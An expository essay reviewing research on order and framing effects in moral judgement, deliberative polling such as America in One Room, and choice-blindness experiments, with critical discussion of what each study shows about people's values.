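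The order in which philosophers saw the dilemmas also seemed to affect the principles they endorsed. According to the doctrine of double effect, killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them, which would explain why Push is worse than Switch. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012), 62% of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas favoured the same response, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. Among people with a PhD in philosophy who specialised or were competent in ethics, it was 62% against 29%.

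Schwitzgebel concludes that philosophers were choosing principles after the fact to rationalise their judgements. Jeremy Pierce, commenting on the post, objected that finding a principle to fit one's judgements is a perfectly good way to do ethics. This is the second step of reflective equilibrium. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is what drove the judgements, since no philosopher would accept the order of the questions as a reason for a moral principle. His reply is a good one, and it also applies to reflective equilibrium. People who condemned Push and then judged Switch to match were making their judgements consistent, as the method recommends, and this is how the order of the questions influenced their answers.

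The order effect on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect did not replicate in a larger study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 59% endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62% after seeing it second. The two studies differed in several ways, including the other dilemmas people saw, but the 2012 finding about principles now looks much less secure.

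The finding about cases held up well. Across the whole sample, 45% rated Push and Switch as equally good or bad when Push came first, compared with 24% when Switch came first. Some people saw Drop instead of Push. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. With both versions combined, the figures for philosophy professors specialising in ethics were 56% and 26%. The gap for other philosophers was smaller (52% and 42%), but with only 99 specialists, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

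Wording mattered even more. In versions of Kahneman and Tversky's disease problem, people chose between a sure outcome and a gamble. When the options described lives saved, 32% of philosophers and 43% of non-philosophers chose the gamble. When the options described deaths, 79% of philosophers and 83% of non-philosophers did.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the first boxcar dilemma (a median of 98 seconds, compared with 49) and were less likely to rate the two dilemmas equally (39% against 54%), so thinking longer changed their answers. But the order and wording of the questions influenced them just as much as the other participants. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion,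 or were experts on these problems, were no less affected, although these groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit. Asking people whether their minds are made up is therefore no substitute for asking them the original question again.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five kinds of framing and found somewhat more encouraging results. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark, which will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople's agreement that he should do so depended on whether the statement mentioned saving the five or killing the fisherman, but this wording had no statistically significant effect on moral philosophers. Only the framing of a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble significantly affected the philosophers. But when they combined all five scenarios, Horvath and Wiegmann found no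 significant difference between the two groups in the size of the framing effect, so the evidence that philosophers have an advantage is thin.

A minute or two of thought about a single case falls far short of reflective equilibrium. Nobody in these experiments worked through several rounds of revision or saw how they would have answered in the other order. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium say that psychology belongs among the background theories, so a person who knows about order effects can allow for them. But the philosophers in the 2015 study who knew about framing effects were no better at resisting them, and it is hard for people to correct for an influence they don't notice.

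People may do better if they can see where a different order would have led them. Someone who has condemned Push and then Switch could go back and consider Switch as if it had come first, and the woman could work through her four judgements again on another day, starting with the patient instead of the party. If she reaches different principles, the researcher should show her both sets, along with the judgement she gave up for each, and let her choose between them or leave the conflict unresolved.

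## Deliberative polling

A person who works towards reflective equilibrium alone meets only the arguments that they or a researcher happen to think of. The political scientist James Fishkin developed a method that brings in other people. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of the public before and after balanced briefing, small-group discussion and questions to experts. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, describe the usual procedure:

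1. Researchers draw a random sample and survey it before anyone has seen any materials.
2. They invite the same people to an event, usually lasting a weekend, and send those who accept a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks it for accuracy and balance.
3. At the event, participants join small groups at random. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil, encourages quiet people, and makes sure the group covers every major argument in the briefing.
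4. Each group agrees on questions to put to panels of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original questions again, in confidence. They never vote as a group or have to reach agreement.
6. In many polls, a separate random sample answers the questions without deliberating.

When this control group answers both surveys, it shows how much answers change when people are simply asked again. It also shows whether news during the same weeks would have changed people's answers anyway.

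### What the public would think

Fishkin and Luskin think ordinary polls mostly collect non-attitudes, or opinions that are barely more than that. They designed the deliberative poll to show what the public would think about an issue if people had good conditions for considering it. They compare it to the thought experiments of political philosophy, except that people actually carry it out.

A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it deliberated. In one held just before Britain's 1997 general election, the Liberal Democrats gained about 20% of the votes, taken equally from the two larger parties. Labour then won the election in a landslide. On Fishkin's account, the two results do not conflict, because the country had not deliberated before it voted.

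Suppose a deliberative poll asked how an AI assistant should treat the truth, and support for "never lie, but you need not say everything" rose from 50% to 70%. That would be good evidence that more of the public would support the rule after a similar weekend of deliberation. It would not show that 70% of people already held this view without realising it, or that any particular person who switched already had commitments that settled the question.

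Fishkin and Luskin sometimes write that many participants come to realise that "the positions they initially held were not where they really wanted to be". Surveys taken before and after deliberation cannot establish this, because someone whom the group had talked into a new position would answer the second survey the same way as someone who had discovered what they really wanted.

### America in One Room

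*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that brought 526 registered voters from across the United States to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. All but three stayed to the end. Participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions at about the same times.

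The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of each party had chosen 0 or 10, with Democrats and Republicans at opposite ends, and most other members who took a side leaned the same way as their party's extremes. By Sunday, the two parties' average ratings had moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26. The control group's averages hardly changed. Here are four of the proposals:

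| Average rating, before → after | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 8.9 → 9.1 | 3.7 → 4.5 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

Some of the changes are very large. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democrats' support for the most ambitious plans to redistribute wealth fell by as much as 40 percentage points.

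The gap between the parties can narrow even when both move in the same direction. This happened on refugees, where Republicans moved further than Democrats. On the Green New Deal, a plan for heavy investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, Republicans became a little more opposed and the gap grew slightly.

### Ten months and a year later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again. They combined each person's answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from liberal to conservative. Over the weekend, participants moved left on four of the five topics and right on the economy. By July 2020, ten months later, they had moved much of the way back. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the remaining effect seemed to disappear.

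Fishkin and colleagues reply that this reversion does not matter for public consultation, which aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. That reply is reasonable for a government choosing a policy, but less reassuring for someone who wants to record what a participant values, because the participant gave one answer in August, another in September and something close to the first the following July.

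The reversal doesn't show that the weekend manufactured the September answers, because a bitter election campaign came in between and put pressure on people. But if participants had discovered in Dallas what they had wanted all along, we might expect the change to have lasted longer.

When asked in October 2020 how they intended to vote, the control group favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points, while the participants favoured him by 28.2. Fishkin and colleagues argue that the weekend made people more engaged with politics, which affected their votes even after their policy views had moved back towards where they started. This may be right, but it is odd that such a large difference in voting intentions outlasted the difference in policy views. Part of the gap may also come from who took part, since the participants were willing to spend a long weekend in Dallas talking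 about politics with strangers.

In 2021, the organisers held a larger event about climate and energy. It took place online, with software instead of human moderators. The 962 participants deliberated in 104 groups, and another 661 people formed a control group. Participants' answers changed significantly more than the control group's on 22 of 27 polarised questions. Most changes favoured stronger action on climate change, although Democrats also became more supportive of new nuclear plants.

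A year later, just before the midterm elections, taking part had no clear overall effect on whether people wanted Democrats to control Congress, but participants' preferences depended more on how much they cared about the climate. Participants who called it their most important issue were 10% more likely to want a Democratic Congress than people in the control group who said the same, while those who considered it unimportant were 23% less likely. The organisers take this as a sign that deliberation led people to vote on the issues.

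The comparison has a weakness, because the researchers measured importance after the event. If the event persuaded some wavering voters that climate matters, those voters would leave the group who think it unimportant, and only the most sceptical participants would remain. That group would then be less likely to want a Democratic Congress than its counterpart in the control group, even if the event changed no votes.

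### Information or discussion?

A deliberative poll combines reading, discussion, experts and several days away from home, so researchers cannot tell from the overall result which of these changed people's answers. Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers have tested the parts separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

A poll held before Denmark's 2000 referendum on the euro gives a more detailed picture, because researchers also surveyed participants as they arrived. In the weeks before, supporters and opponents of the euro had mostly learned facts that suited their own side. Over the weekend, both groups learned more of the facts they had been avoiding, but their voting intentions barely changed. Fishkin and Luskin suggest that the Danes knew the subject well, having already voted in six referendums on Europe. People can evidently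 learn the other side's best facts without changing their answer, as we would expect if their commitments had already settled it.

In most of their other polls, Fishkin and Luskin found that the people who knew most by the end accounted for most of the overall change in opinion. Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, tested this against another explanation, using transcripts of a January 2004 online deliberative poll. The analysis covered 264 people in 15 groups, who spent five hours discussing subjects such as the Iraq war and free trade. Coders recorded whom each speaker addressed and how well the speaker justified the point.

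Justified arguments from one participant to another predicted changes of opinion, but gains in knowledge did not. On all four issues that Westwood could analyse fully, each such argument from a more liberal participant was associated with a shift of 0.2 to 0.3 points in the liberal direction on a five-point scale. Arguments from more conservative participants were associated with smaller shifts in the conservative direction on three of the four. Westwood suggests that the results differ from those of earlier polls because of the subject. Many earlier polls dealt with obscure policies that participants had to learn about before they could form a view, whereas most Americans in 2004 already had opinions about Iraq.

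Westwood concludes that persuasion caused the changes, but ordinary wavering could produce some of the same pattern. Someone who starts at the conservative end of the scale can hear only from more liberal people, and any wavering can only move their answer in the liberal direction. The analysis accounted for how far each person started from the middle of their group, but not for which side they started on. Speakers may also have directed their arguments at people who already seemed to be wavering.

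Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, had AI models rate the support expressed in 6,232 statements, from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive). The statements came from a 2021 deliberative poll of 617 young Americans in 116 groups. In groups where the discussion was more favourable to a proposal, members' support for it rose more, even after the researchers adjusted for the group's average opinion at the start. A one-point increase in expressed support went with a 1.6-point rise in members' support on a ten-point scale, and a 1.2-point rise among people who said nothing on that topic.

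The link was stronger in groups that justified their claims more, while new ideas made no detectable difference. But "justification" here meant giving examples or anecdotes, and an anecdote can be moving without being a good reason.

Participants were randomly assigned to these groups. If the discussion caused the shifts, someone might have reached a different answer in another group, and at least part of their answer would be manufactured rather than revealed. The study can't establish that the discussion caused the shifts. It had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already persuaded them.

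### An eight-point jump

Polling people partway through an event can help separate the effects of its parts. In *What actually changes people's minds in a deliberation?*, the British innovation foundation Nesta describes an event it held in February 2026 with the Electoral Commission and another partner. Seventy-two members of the public considered six ways to reform political party funding. Each person divided 10 points among the six options three times.

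Participants gave 13% of all the points to more public funding after learning how the current system works, and 14% after expert videos and small-group discussion. They then learned how Ireland, South Australia and the United States fund their parties, and the figure rose to 22%, tying with limits on donations for the highest share. Nesta concludes that the foreign examples caused nearly all of the increase, with the American system serving as a warning and the South Australian one as proof that public funding could work.

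Nesta reports no control group, which leaves other explanations open. Some people may have needed time to absorb the discussion, and would have moved their points on the third vote whatever they had just seen. The examples might also have had little effect without the earlier videos and discussion. A group that voted a third time without seeing the examples could have tested the first possibility, and a group that saw them at the start could have tested the second.

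The percentages are also shares of points, not of people. The participants had 720 points in total, so the jump of eight percentage points was a shift of about 58 points. Six people could have produced it by each moving all 10 of their points to public funding.

### Who agrees with whom

Goyal and colleagues also studied two online polls, one on virtual reality in 2022 with 6,342 participants and one on generative AI in 2023 with 1,529. Organisers had randomly assigned people to deliberate or to answer only the two surveys. The researchers wanted to know whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom, which averages can hide. If everyone becomes one point more favourable, the average rises but people stay in the same order from least to most favourable.

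Their measure, Kendall's τ, compares every possible pair of people. It equals the share of pairs who stay in the same order from one survey to the next, minus the share who swap places. Since the two shares add up to 1, the share who swap is

(1 − τ)/2

On a typical question in 2022, τ was 0.296 for the control group and 0.248 for those who deliberated, so about 35% of pairs swapped places without deliberation and 38% with it. In 2023, the figures were 31% and 34%. Deliberation increased swapping on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023, but the increase was small compared with the swapping that happened when people simply answered again.

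Goyal and colleagues suggest that the extra reshuffling reflects real reconsideration, because people who were only drifting towards the group's average would stay in the same order. But people could also have swapped places because each small group pulled its members in a different direction, or because some participants answered the second survey more carelessly.

People in the control groups also moved closer to agreement. In 2022, the variance of their answers fell on 69 of the 71 questions. Among people who deliberated, it fell on 43 and rose on 28. Without a control group, an organiser could easily have credited discussion with a small move towards consensus that repeating the survey would have produced anyway.

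### Do groups push people to extremes?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that groups that lean one way before a discussion tend to lean further that way afterwards, which he calls the "law of group polarization". If nine out of twelve people favour a proposal, the group will hear more arguments for it than against it, including some that its supporters hadn't thought of. People also adjust their views to fit in with the group. If Sunstein is right, a participant's final answer depends partly on which side happened to have more people.

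Fishkin and Luskin reply that the best evidence for the law of group polarization comes from mock juries, which have to agree on a verdict. In a deliberative poll, the briefing and the moderator supply arguments that the group might lack, and nobody has to reveal their final answer. About half the groups in the polls Fishkin and Luskin analysed became more extreme. Westwood similarly found that, on each issue, roughly a quarter of people moved towards the end of the scale and a similar number moved towards the middle.

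This is a good defence of deliberative polls, but not of group discussion in general. In a Finnish experiment, the political scientist Kim Strandberg and colleagues found that groups with a facilitator and discussion rules polarised less than groups without them. Researchers who ask people to discuss their values without this structure can't count on the same protection against polarisation.

### Do privileged people dominate?

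Political theorists such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young also object that deliberation rewards a formal, confident way of speaking that is more common among privileged people, so those people's views will prevail whatever their merits. In 2005, Fishkin and Luskin could answer only that neither they nor most participants had the impression that a few people dominated.

Transcripts from the 2021 poll of young Americans provide better evidence. Men spoke for 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second, after allowing for race and education. White participants spoke for about a quarter longer than others. But each group's average opinion moved towards the initial views of its more privileged members only about half the time. The highest figure was 58%, for the views of highly educated white men.

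Talking more therefore did not give people much more influence, at least on the direction of change. But the comparison does not measure how far each group moved, and most participants were college students, so the differences in status were probably smaller than in the country as a whole.

### The power of the briefing

The organisers of a deliberative poll choose the proposals, arguments, experts and examples. Their safeguards include advisory boards with opposing views and, in Dallas, neutral fact-checkers who answered participants' questions. Fishkin and colleagues point out that the Dallas participants moved right on the economy and left on the other topics, which suggests that the organisers were not simply pushing everyone towards one party.

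That reply addresses a general political slant, not choices about a single issue. In Nesta's event, the organisers chose the three foreign systems. One of them, South Australia's, bans private donations and pays parties according to their votes, and participants took it as evidence that such a system was feasible. If they had heard instead about a country where public funding had kept unpopular parties alive, they might have moved their points elsewhere. Both selections could be accurate, and an advisory board might have approved either.

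Fishkin and Luskin listed the effect of the briefing materials among their open questions. If all participants read the same briefing, however carefully balanced, researchers cannot tell whether a different one would have led them to other conclusions. To test this, two boards could prepare separate briefings on the same issue, and organisers could give each to a randomly chosen half of the sample. Similar conclusions in both halves would suggest that the organisers' choices matter less.

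### Do people know that they have changed?

If deliberation works by giving people better reasons, they should be able to tell when it has changed their minds. Researchers tested this at two events in Finland, one on nuclear power in 2006 with 135 participants and one on immigration in 2012 with 207. They asked participants afterwards whether their position had changed, and compared the replies with participants' answers to questions asked both before and after the event.

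At each event, only about one participant in five said their position had changed. Yet participants in the nuclear power discussion switched sides on an average of about two of its eight questions. People who switched sides more often were somewhat more likely to say they had changed, but the correlations were weak (0.19 and 0.24). Those who moved further in the direction they already leaned were less likely to say so (−0.32 and −0.20).

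The researchers conclude that people are mostly unaware of how their opinions change, and especially of becoming more extreme. The conclusion about extremity may be too harsh. A woman who somewhat favoured nuclear power and now strongly favours it can truthfully say that her position hasn't changed, because she is still in favour. Some of the recorded switches were probably ordinary wavering, which nobody would remember as a change of mind, but this comparison had no control group to show how many.

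Even so, asking participants whether a discussion changed their minds is a poor substitute for surveying them before and after. Their accounts of what influenced them call for the same caution. In Dallas, more than 90% strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is reassuring about the moderators' behavior, but people who don't notice that their answers have changed are unlikely to know why.

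## Choice blindness, or defending answers one never gave

The Finnish participants changed some of their own answers without noticing. In choice blindness, which psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have studied for two decades, an experimenter secretly changes a person's answer, and the person then defends the new one. Although an honest interviewer would never do this, most interviewers ask people to explain their values, and secret swaps can show how much those explanations tell us.

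### Two faces and a hidden card

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the photograph showed the face they had just rejected. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) explains the trick. The experimenter had hidden a copy of the other photograph behind each one. He laid the photographs face down before sliding one across, and used his sleeve to cover the one left behind.

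People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, according to *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* (Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett, 2019). Even when the two faces looked quite different and people had unlimited time to choose, they noticed no more than 27%. Counting the swaps that people said only afterwards they had suspected, 70% still went undetected, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014). Before revealing the trick, the researchers asked people whether they would notice if someone switched their choice, and almost everyone said yes.

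Most people readily explained choices they had not made. One said, "I chose her because she had dark hair." Some mentioned features that only the face in their hand had, which cannot have been why they chose the other face. Others mentioned features that only the original face had, so at least some of their original reasons remained after the swap.

Giving such reasons sincerely is called confabulation. An earlier example came from 1977, when Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among several identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the pair on the right, but they explained their choice by the quality or the knitting. Nisbett and Wilson could infer that these explanations were false only from the pattern across many shoppers, whereas a swap can reveal a false explanation from one person. Johansson's team also compared people's explanations of swapped and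 unswapped choices for qualities such as certainty, detail and emotion, and found no significant differences, so a listener would have had little chance of telling which were confabulated.

### Moral and political views

Few people have much at stake in choosing between two strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

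The first page of the survey had a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When people turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and uncovered reversed versions of the statements. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now seemed to strongly agree that it should be permitted. The experimenter then had people read out and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed.

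People detected 44% of the reversals of principles and 50% of the reversals of current issues, including cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Those who objected at the time usually thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. 69% of people missed at least one of their two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged which side each explanation supported. The raters unanimously judged that 53% of people had argued at least once for the opposite of their stated view.

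People were better at catching reversals of their stronger answers, but they still missed 31% of those at the very ends of the scale. This difference probably overstates how much strong views help people notice the trick, because reversing a 9 produces a 1, while reversing a 6 produces a 4, which is much easier to overlook. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching the reversals.

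A second study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), used a similar trick during a Swedish general election. The researchers altered people's answers on issues that divided the left- and right-wing coalitions, so that each person's total score put them in the opposite camp. People detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. Some people changed how they intended to vote after they had explained several of the altered answers and heard their score.

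The effect on voting did not carry over to Argentina. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, had three trained magicians repeat the trick with 56 people in Buenos Aires shortly before the 2015 presidential election. People detected 40% of the swaps, but nobody switched candidates. Some explained that they could never vote for the other side, and others that the questions had missed what mattered to them. Of the 3,106 people who finished an online version, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Evidently, people can accept a false record of their views on particular policies without changing a larger commitment.

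### Were the first answers real?

Hall and his colleagues considered using choice blindness to test whether an attitude is real. Anyone who accepted a swapped answer as their own would be counted as having no opinion on that question. The researchers were reluctant to adopt this test because it would mean that about half of Swedes had no views on the most prominent moral questions of the day.

Their reluctance seems justified. Zaller and Feldman's theory that most people have several conflicting considerations about an issue offers a better explanation. A man who wants the police to catch terrorists and also wants his email to stay private can argue for either side of the surveillance question. If he sees his name beside an answer he didn't give, he can defend it with considerations he really does hold, even though they aren't why he gave his first answer.

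### A week later

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, looked at whether people go on holding the swapped views. They analysed the answers of 140 people in one experiment at Lund University and 232 in a repeat, after leaving out those who missed a session or had equipment trouble. Each experiment had the same steps:

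1. Participants used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, on a line from 0 to 100, and how confident they were.
2. The experimenter went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these across the midpoint, to a random position between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85.
3. A randomly chosen half of the participants only read out each answer and confirmed what it meant. The other half also explained why they held that view. Anyone could press a button to change an answer.
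4. A few minutes later, participants rated the same four statements again on paper, among others. They did so once more after about a week.

People corrected 48% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They had been more confident about the answers they corrected, by 14 points out of 100 in the first experiment and 19 in the second. People who did better on a short test of careful thinking also corrected more answers, but those who described themselves as more involved in politics did not.

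The researchers combined both experiments to estimate how far answers moved towards the false one. Adding up their estimates gives these average shifts, in points on the 100-point line:

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer and only confirmed it | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted the false answer and explained it | 30 | 20 |
| Corrected the false answer, having only confirmed answers | 3 | 2 |
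| Corrected the false answer, having explained answers | 4 | 2 |

A week after people accepted a false answer, 41% of their responses in the first experiment and 47% in the second had crossed the scale's midpoint to the other side of the issue. Only 12% and 17% crossed when the software had left the original answer alone, which shows how often people switch sides when simply asked again.

That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the people who accepted a false answer had often been less sure to begin with. Counting every altered answer, including the ones people corrected, is fairer because the software chose at random which answers to alter. By that count, about 26% of altered answers in the first experiment and 27% in the second had crossed the midpoint a week later. The trick made people change sides on roughly 10 to 14 more answers in every hundred than they otherwise would have.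 This is still a large effect for a single false entry that only the participants themselves argued for.

These people had stable opinions. Their unaltered answers hardly changed on average, either within the session or over the following week, so people can repeat an answer when simply asked again and still change it after seeing a false record of what they said. The effect may be shorter-lived with faces. Strandberg and colleagues report that an earlier experiment, in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), found a change in people's preferences soon after the swap but none a week later.

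Strandberg and colleagues don't think the participants were irrational. People's own survey answers are normally good evidence of what they think, so someone who half remembers one answer and sees another on the screen might reasonably settle between the two. The shifts in the first few minutes fit this explanation, since they were about half as large as the changes the software had made to the answers.

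### When people explain the false answer

Among people who accepted a false answer, those who explained it moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it, and the gap was as large a week later. This is a concern for anyone who asks people to justify their values. Suppose an interviewer wrongly records that the woman in the earlier example thinks an AI assistant may lie to dying patients to comfort them. If she doesn't notice the mistake and the interviewer asks why she thinks so, she may find good reasons and still believe them a week later. The interviewer would then have a firm answer, a thoughtful explanation and the same answer when the question was asked again, even though the view came from a recording error.

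The same could happen even if the notes were accurate. If she had answered the first question almost at random, asking her to justify the answer might turn a non-attitude into an opinion. The experiments did not test this directly, but in both cases she would be explaining an answer that did not come from her considered view.

But the evidence for the extra 10 points is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned who would explain their answers, but not who would accept the false ones. People who had to explain their answers corrected about 55% of the altered ones, compared with about 45% for people who only confirmed them. This difference was not statistically significant in the researchers' models, but it was about 10 percentage points in both experiments. The people who still accepted a false answer after having to explain it may therefore have been unusually unsure of their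 original view, and so easier to persuade.

When the researchers counted all the altered answers, explaining them added only about 3 points to the shift, a difference that could have been due to chance in either experiment. Asking for reasons may have had two opposing effects, helping some people notice the alteration and increasing the shift among the rest.

Among people who eventually corrected the false answer, those who spent longer talking about it moved further towards it. Talking time made no such difference among those who accepted the answer. Based on informal observation, the researchers think the people who corrected it had often begun arguing for it before they realised it was wrong. Correcting the answer may not completely undo the effect of having argued for it.

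### Believing the answer or arguing for it

People who explain a swapped answer believe that it is their own and also argue for it, and either the belief or the arguing could change their minds. Olson, Artenie and colleagues tried to separate these effects in *Exploring the Mechanism of Choice Blindness*. They asked 145 students about experiential avoidance, the habit of avoiding unpleasant experiences, even potentially useful ones. Each student then explained three answers, with one randomly chosen group explaining their real ones. Another group explained answers that the researchers had secretly altered to show less avoidance, and 80% of this group did not notice. A third group explained similar answers but knew that they were hypothetical.

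A week later, both groups who had explained altered answers reported less avoidance on those items, with no large difference between the groups. The researchers propose that believing an answer is one's own and explaining it can each change attitudes. The Swedish results support the effect of belief, because people who accepted a false answer and merely confirmed it still moved about 10 points a week later. The results from the students who knew that the answers were hypothetical support the effect of explanation.

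The groups typically had fewer than 50 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between students who were deceived and those who weren't. Students in the open version could also see which way the hypothetical answers leaned. They may have guessed that the researchers thought less avoidance was healthier, and answered accordingly. The altered answers all leaned toward less avoidance, so the study can't show whether arguing for more avoidance would have worked as well.

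The change also did not spread to other questions on the same scale, or to related matters such as depression and life satisfaction. If the students had discovered something about themselves, we might expect their answers to similar questions to change too.

The open version matters more for interviewers because it involves no deception. Teachers and therapists often ask people to argue for a view they do not hold, and a researcher might do so to check that someone has considered both sides. If arguing for a view shifts people towards it, asking for arguments on only one side is not neutral.

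### Do people really fail to notice?

Some people may notice a swap but say nothing, perhaps because they trust the experimenter more than their own memory. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested whether people report more swaps when the experimenter seems unreliable. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, which swapped their choice three times. After the first swap, some of them saw a fake Windows error, and an actor came in to fix it, behaving either confidently or as if he didn't know how.

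On the next swap, 44% of those who met the bungling experimenter reported it, compared with 11% of those who met the confident one and 13% of those who saw no error. By the last swap, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Two further experiments, with 41 students and 442 people online, gave participants a poor impression of the researchers beforehand. This also led to more reports of the first swap, but the effect faded again.

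People given a poor impression in those two experiments also reported slightly more swaps that had not happened, so some of the increase may have come from a greater readiness to complain rather than sharper attention. Either way, people who say nothing do not necessarily agree with the record. Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 study in which people detected 80% of swaps after a guided interview about their choice, compared with 33% without one. Careful questioning may therefore help people hold on to their original answer.

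The type of trick may also affect how often people correct altered answers. Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, altered US voters' answers in two experiments. Voters corrected 12% of the changes when the researchers used a magic trick with a paper survey, and 41% when they used a less magical procedure on a computer. The experiments differed in other ways, but one possible reason for the gap is that people know computers malfunction and don't expect marks on paper to move.

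Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, make the strongest case that many people notice the swaps. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer that swapped eight of their choices. Each picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before people explained their choice. People reported 56% of the swaps as they happened. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. They picked 83% of the swapped pairs they had not reported, and about 3% of the unswapped pairs.

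Ten people reported no swaps during the experiment. Nine of them later said they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for whatever picture appeared. On average, people's pupils widened more when they saw a swapped picture than when they saw their real choice, whether or not they reported the swap at the time.

The results were less clear in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of faces, as in the original study. Their pupils again widened at swaps they did not report, but afterwards they could pick out only 29% of those swaps. Grassi and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, which would make them a poor basis for general claims about self-knowledge.

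These samples are small, especially for some comparisons. In the first experiment, pupils didn't clearly widen at swaps that people reported neither at the time nor afterwards, but those data came from only 16 trials with 11 people. In the second, pupils did widen at such swaps, which is odd if people had truly missed them. Wider pupils also don't prove awareness, since mental effort can widen them too. Another group of researchers found the same widening at unreported swaps and attributed it to effort.

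It is also unclear how much the results show about values. Half of the pictures people had to explain were swapped, which gave them many chances to become suspicious, and they could recognise a picture by sight. An answer about surveillance is only a mark on a scale, and people can easily believe they misplaced it. The participants in the park had only two altered answers, on paper, and most of those who objected thought they had made the mistake themselves.

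Even if many of Strandberg's participants noticed the false answers and kept quiet, the lasting change would still need explaining. They filled in the later surveys on paper, and nobody asked them to defend anything. Grassi and colleagues suggest that people knowingly change their minds when they see the other option, and later forget some of what happened. Olson's open version makes this plausible, because the students knew the answers were not theirs and still moved towards them. If participants did secretly notice, choice blindness would be less common than it appears, but people would be no harder to influence.

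### Changing a choice without knowing it

The philosophers Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett offer another interpretation. They imagine a girl called Anna who asks her mother for chocolate ice cream. Her mother mishears, praises her for choosing vanilla and asks why she chose it. Anna replies that vanilla has a more delicate flavour. On what they call the choice error view, Anna still prefers chocolate and is wrong about what she chose. On the choice change view, she now prefers vanilla, and her only mistake is to think she preferred it all along.

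They favour choice change in at least some cases, particularly moral and political ones. They think we should normally believe people who sincerely state a preference and give good reasons for it, and they point out that the new preferences last. When researchers offered people the same pair of faces again, people tended to choose the face they had first rejected but later given reasons for choosing.

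The second argument is not decisive, because someone who wrongly remembers choosing a face may pick it again to be consistent. A better test would tell people about the swap and ask which answer they want to keep. If Anna learns of the swap and still wants vanilla, she has a new preference that she endorses. If she asks for chocolate, she probably accepted vanilla by mistake.

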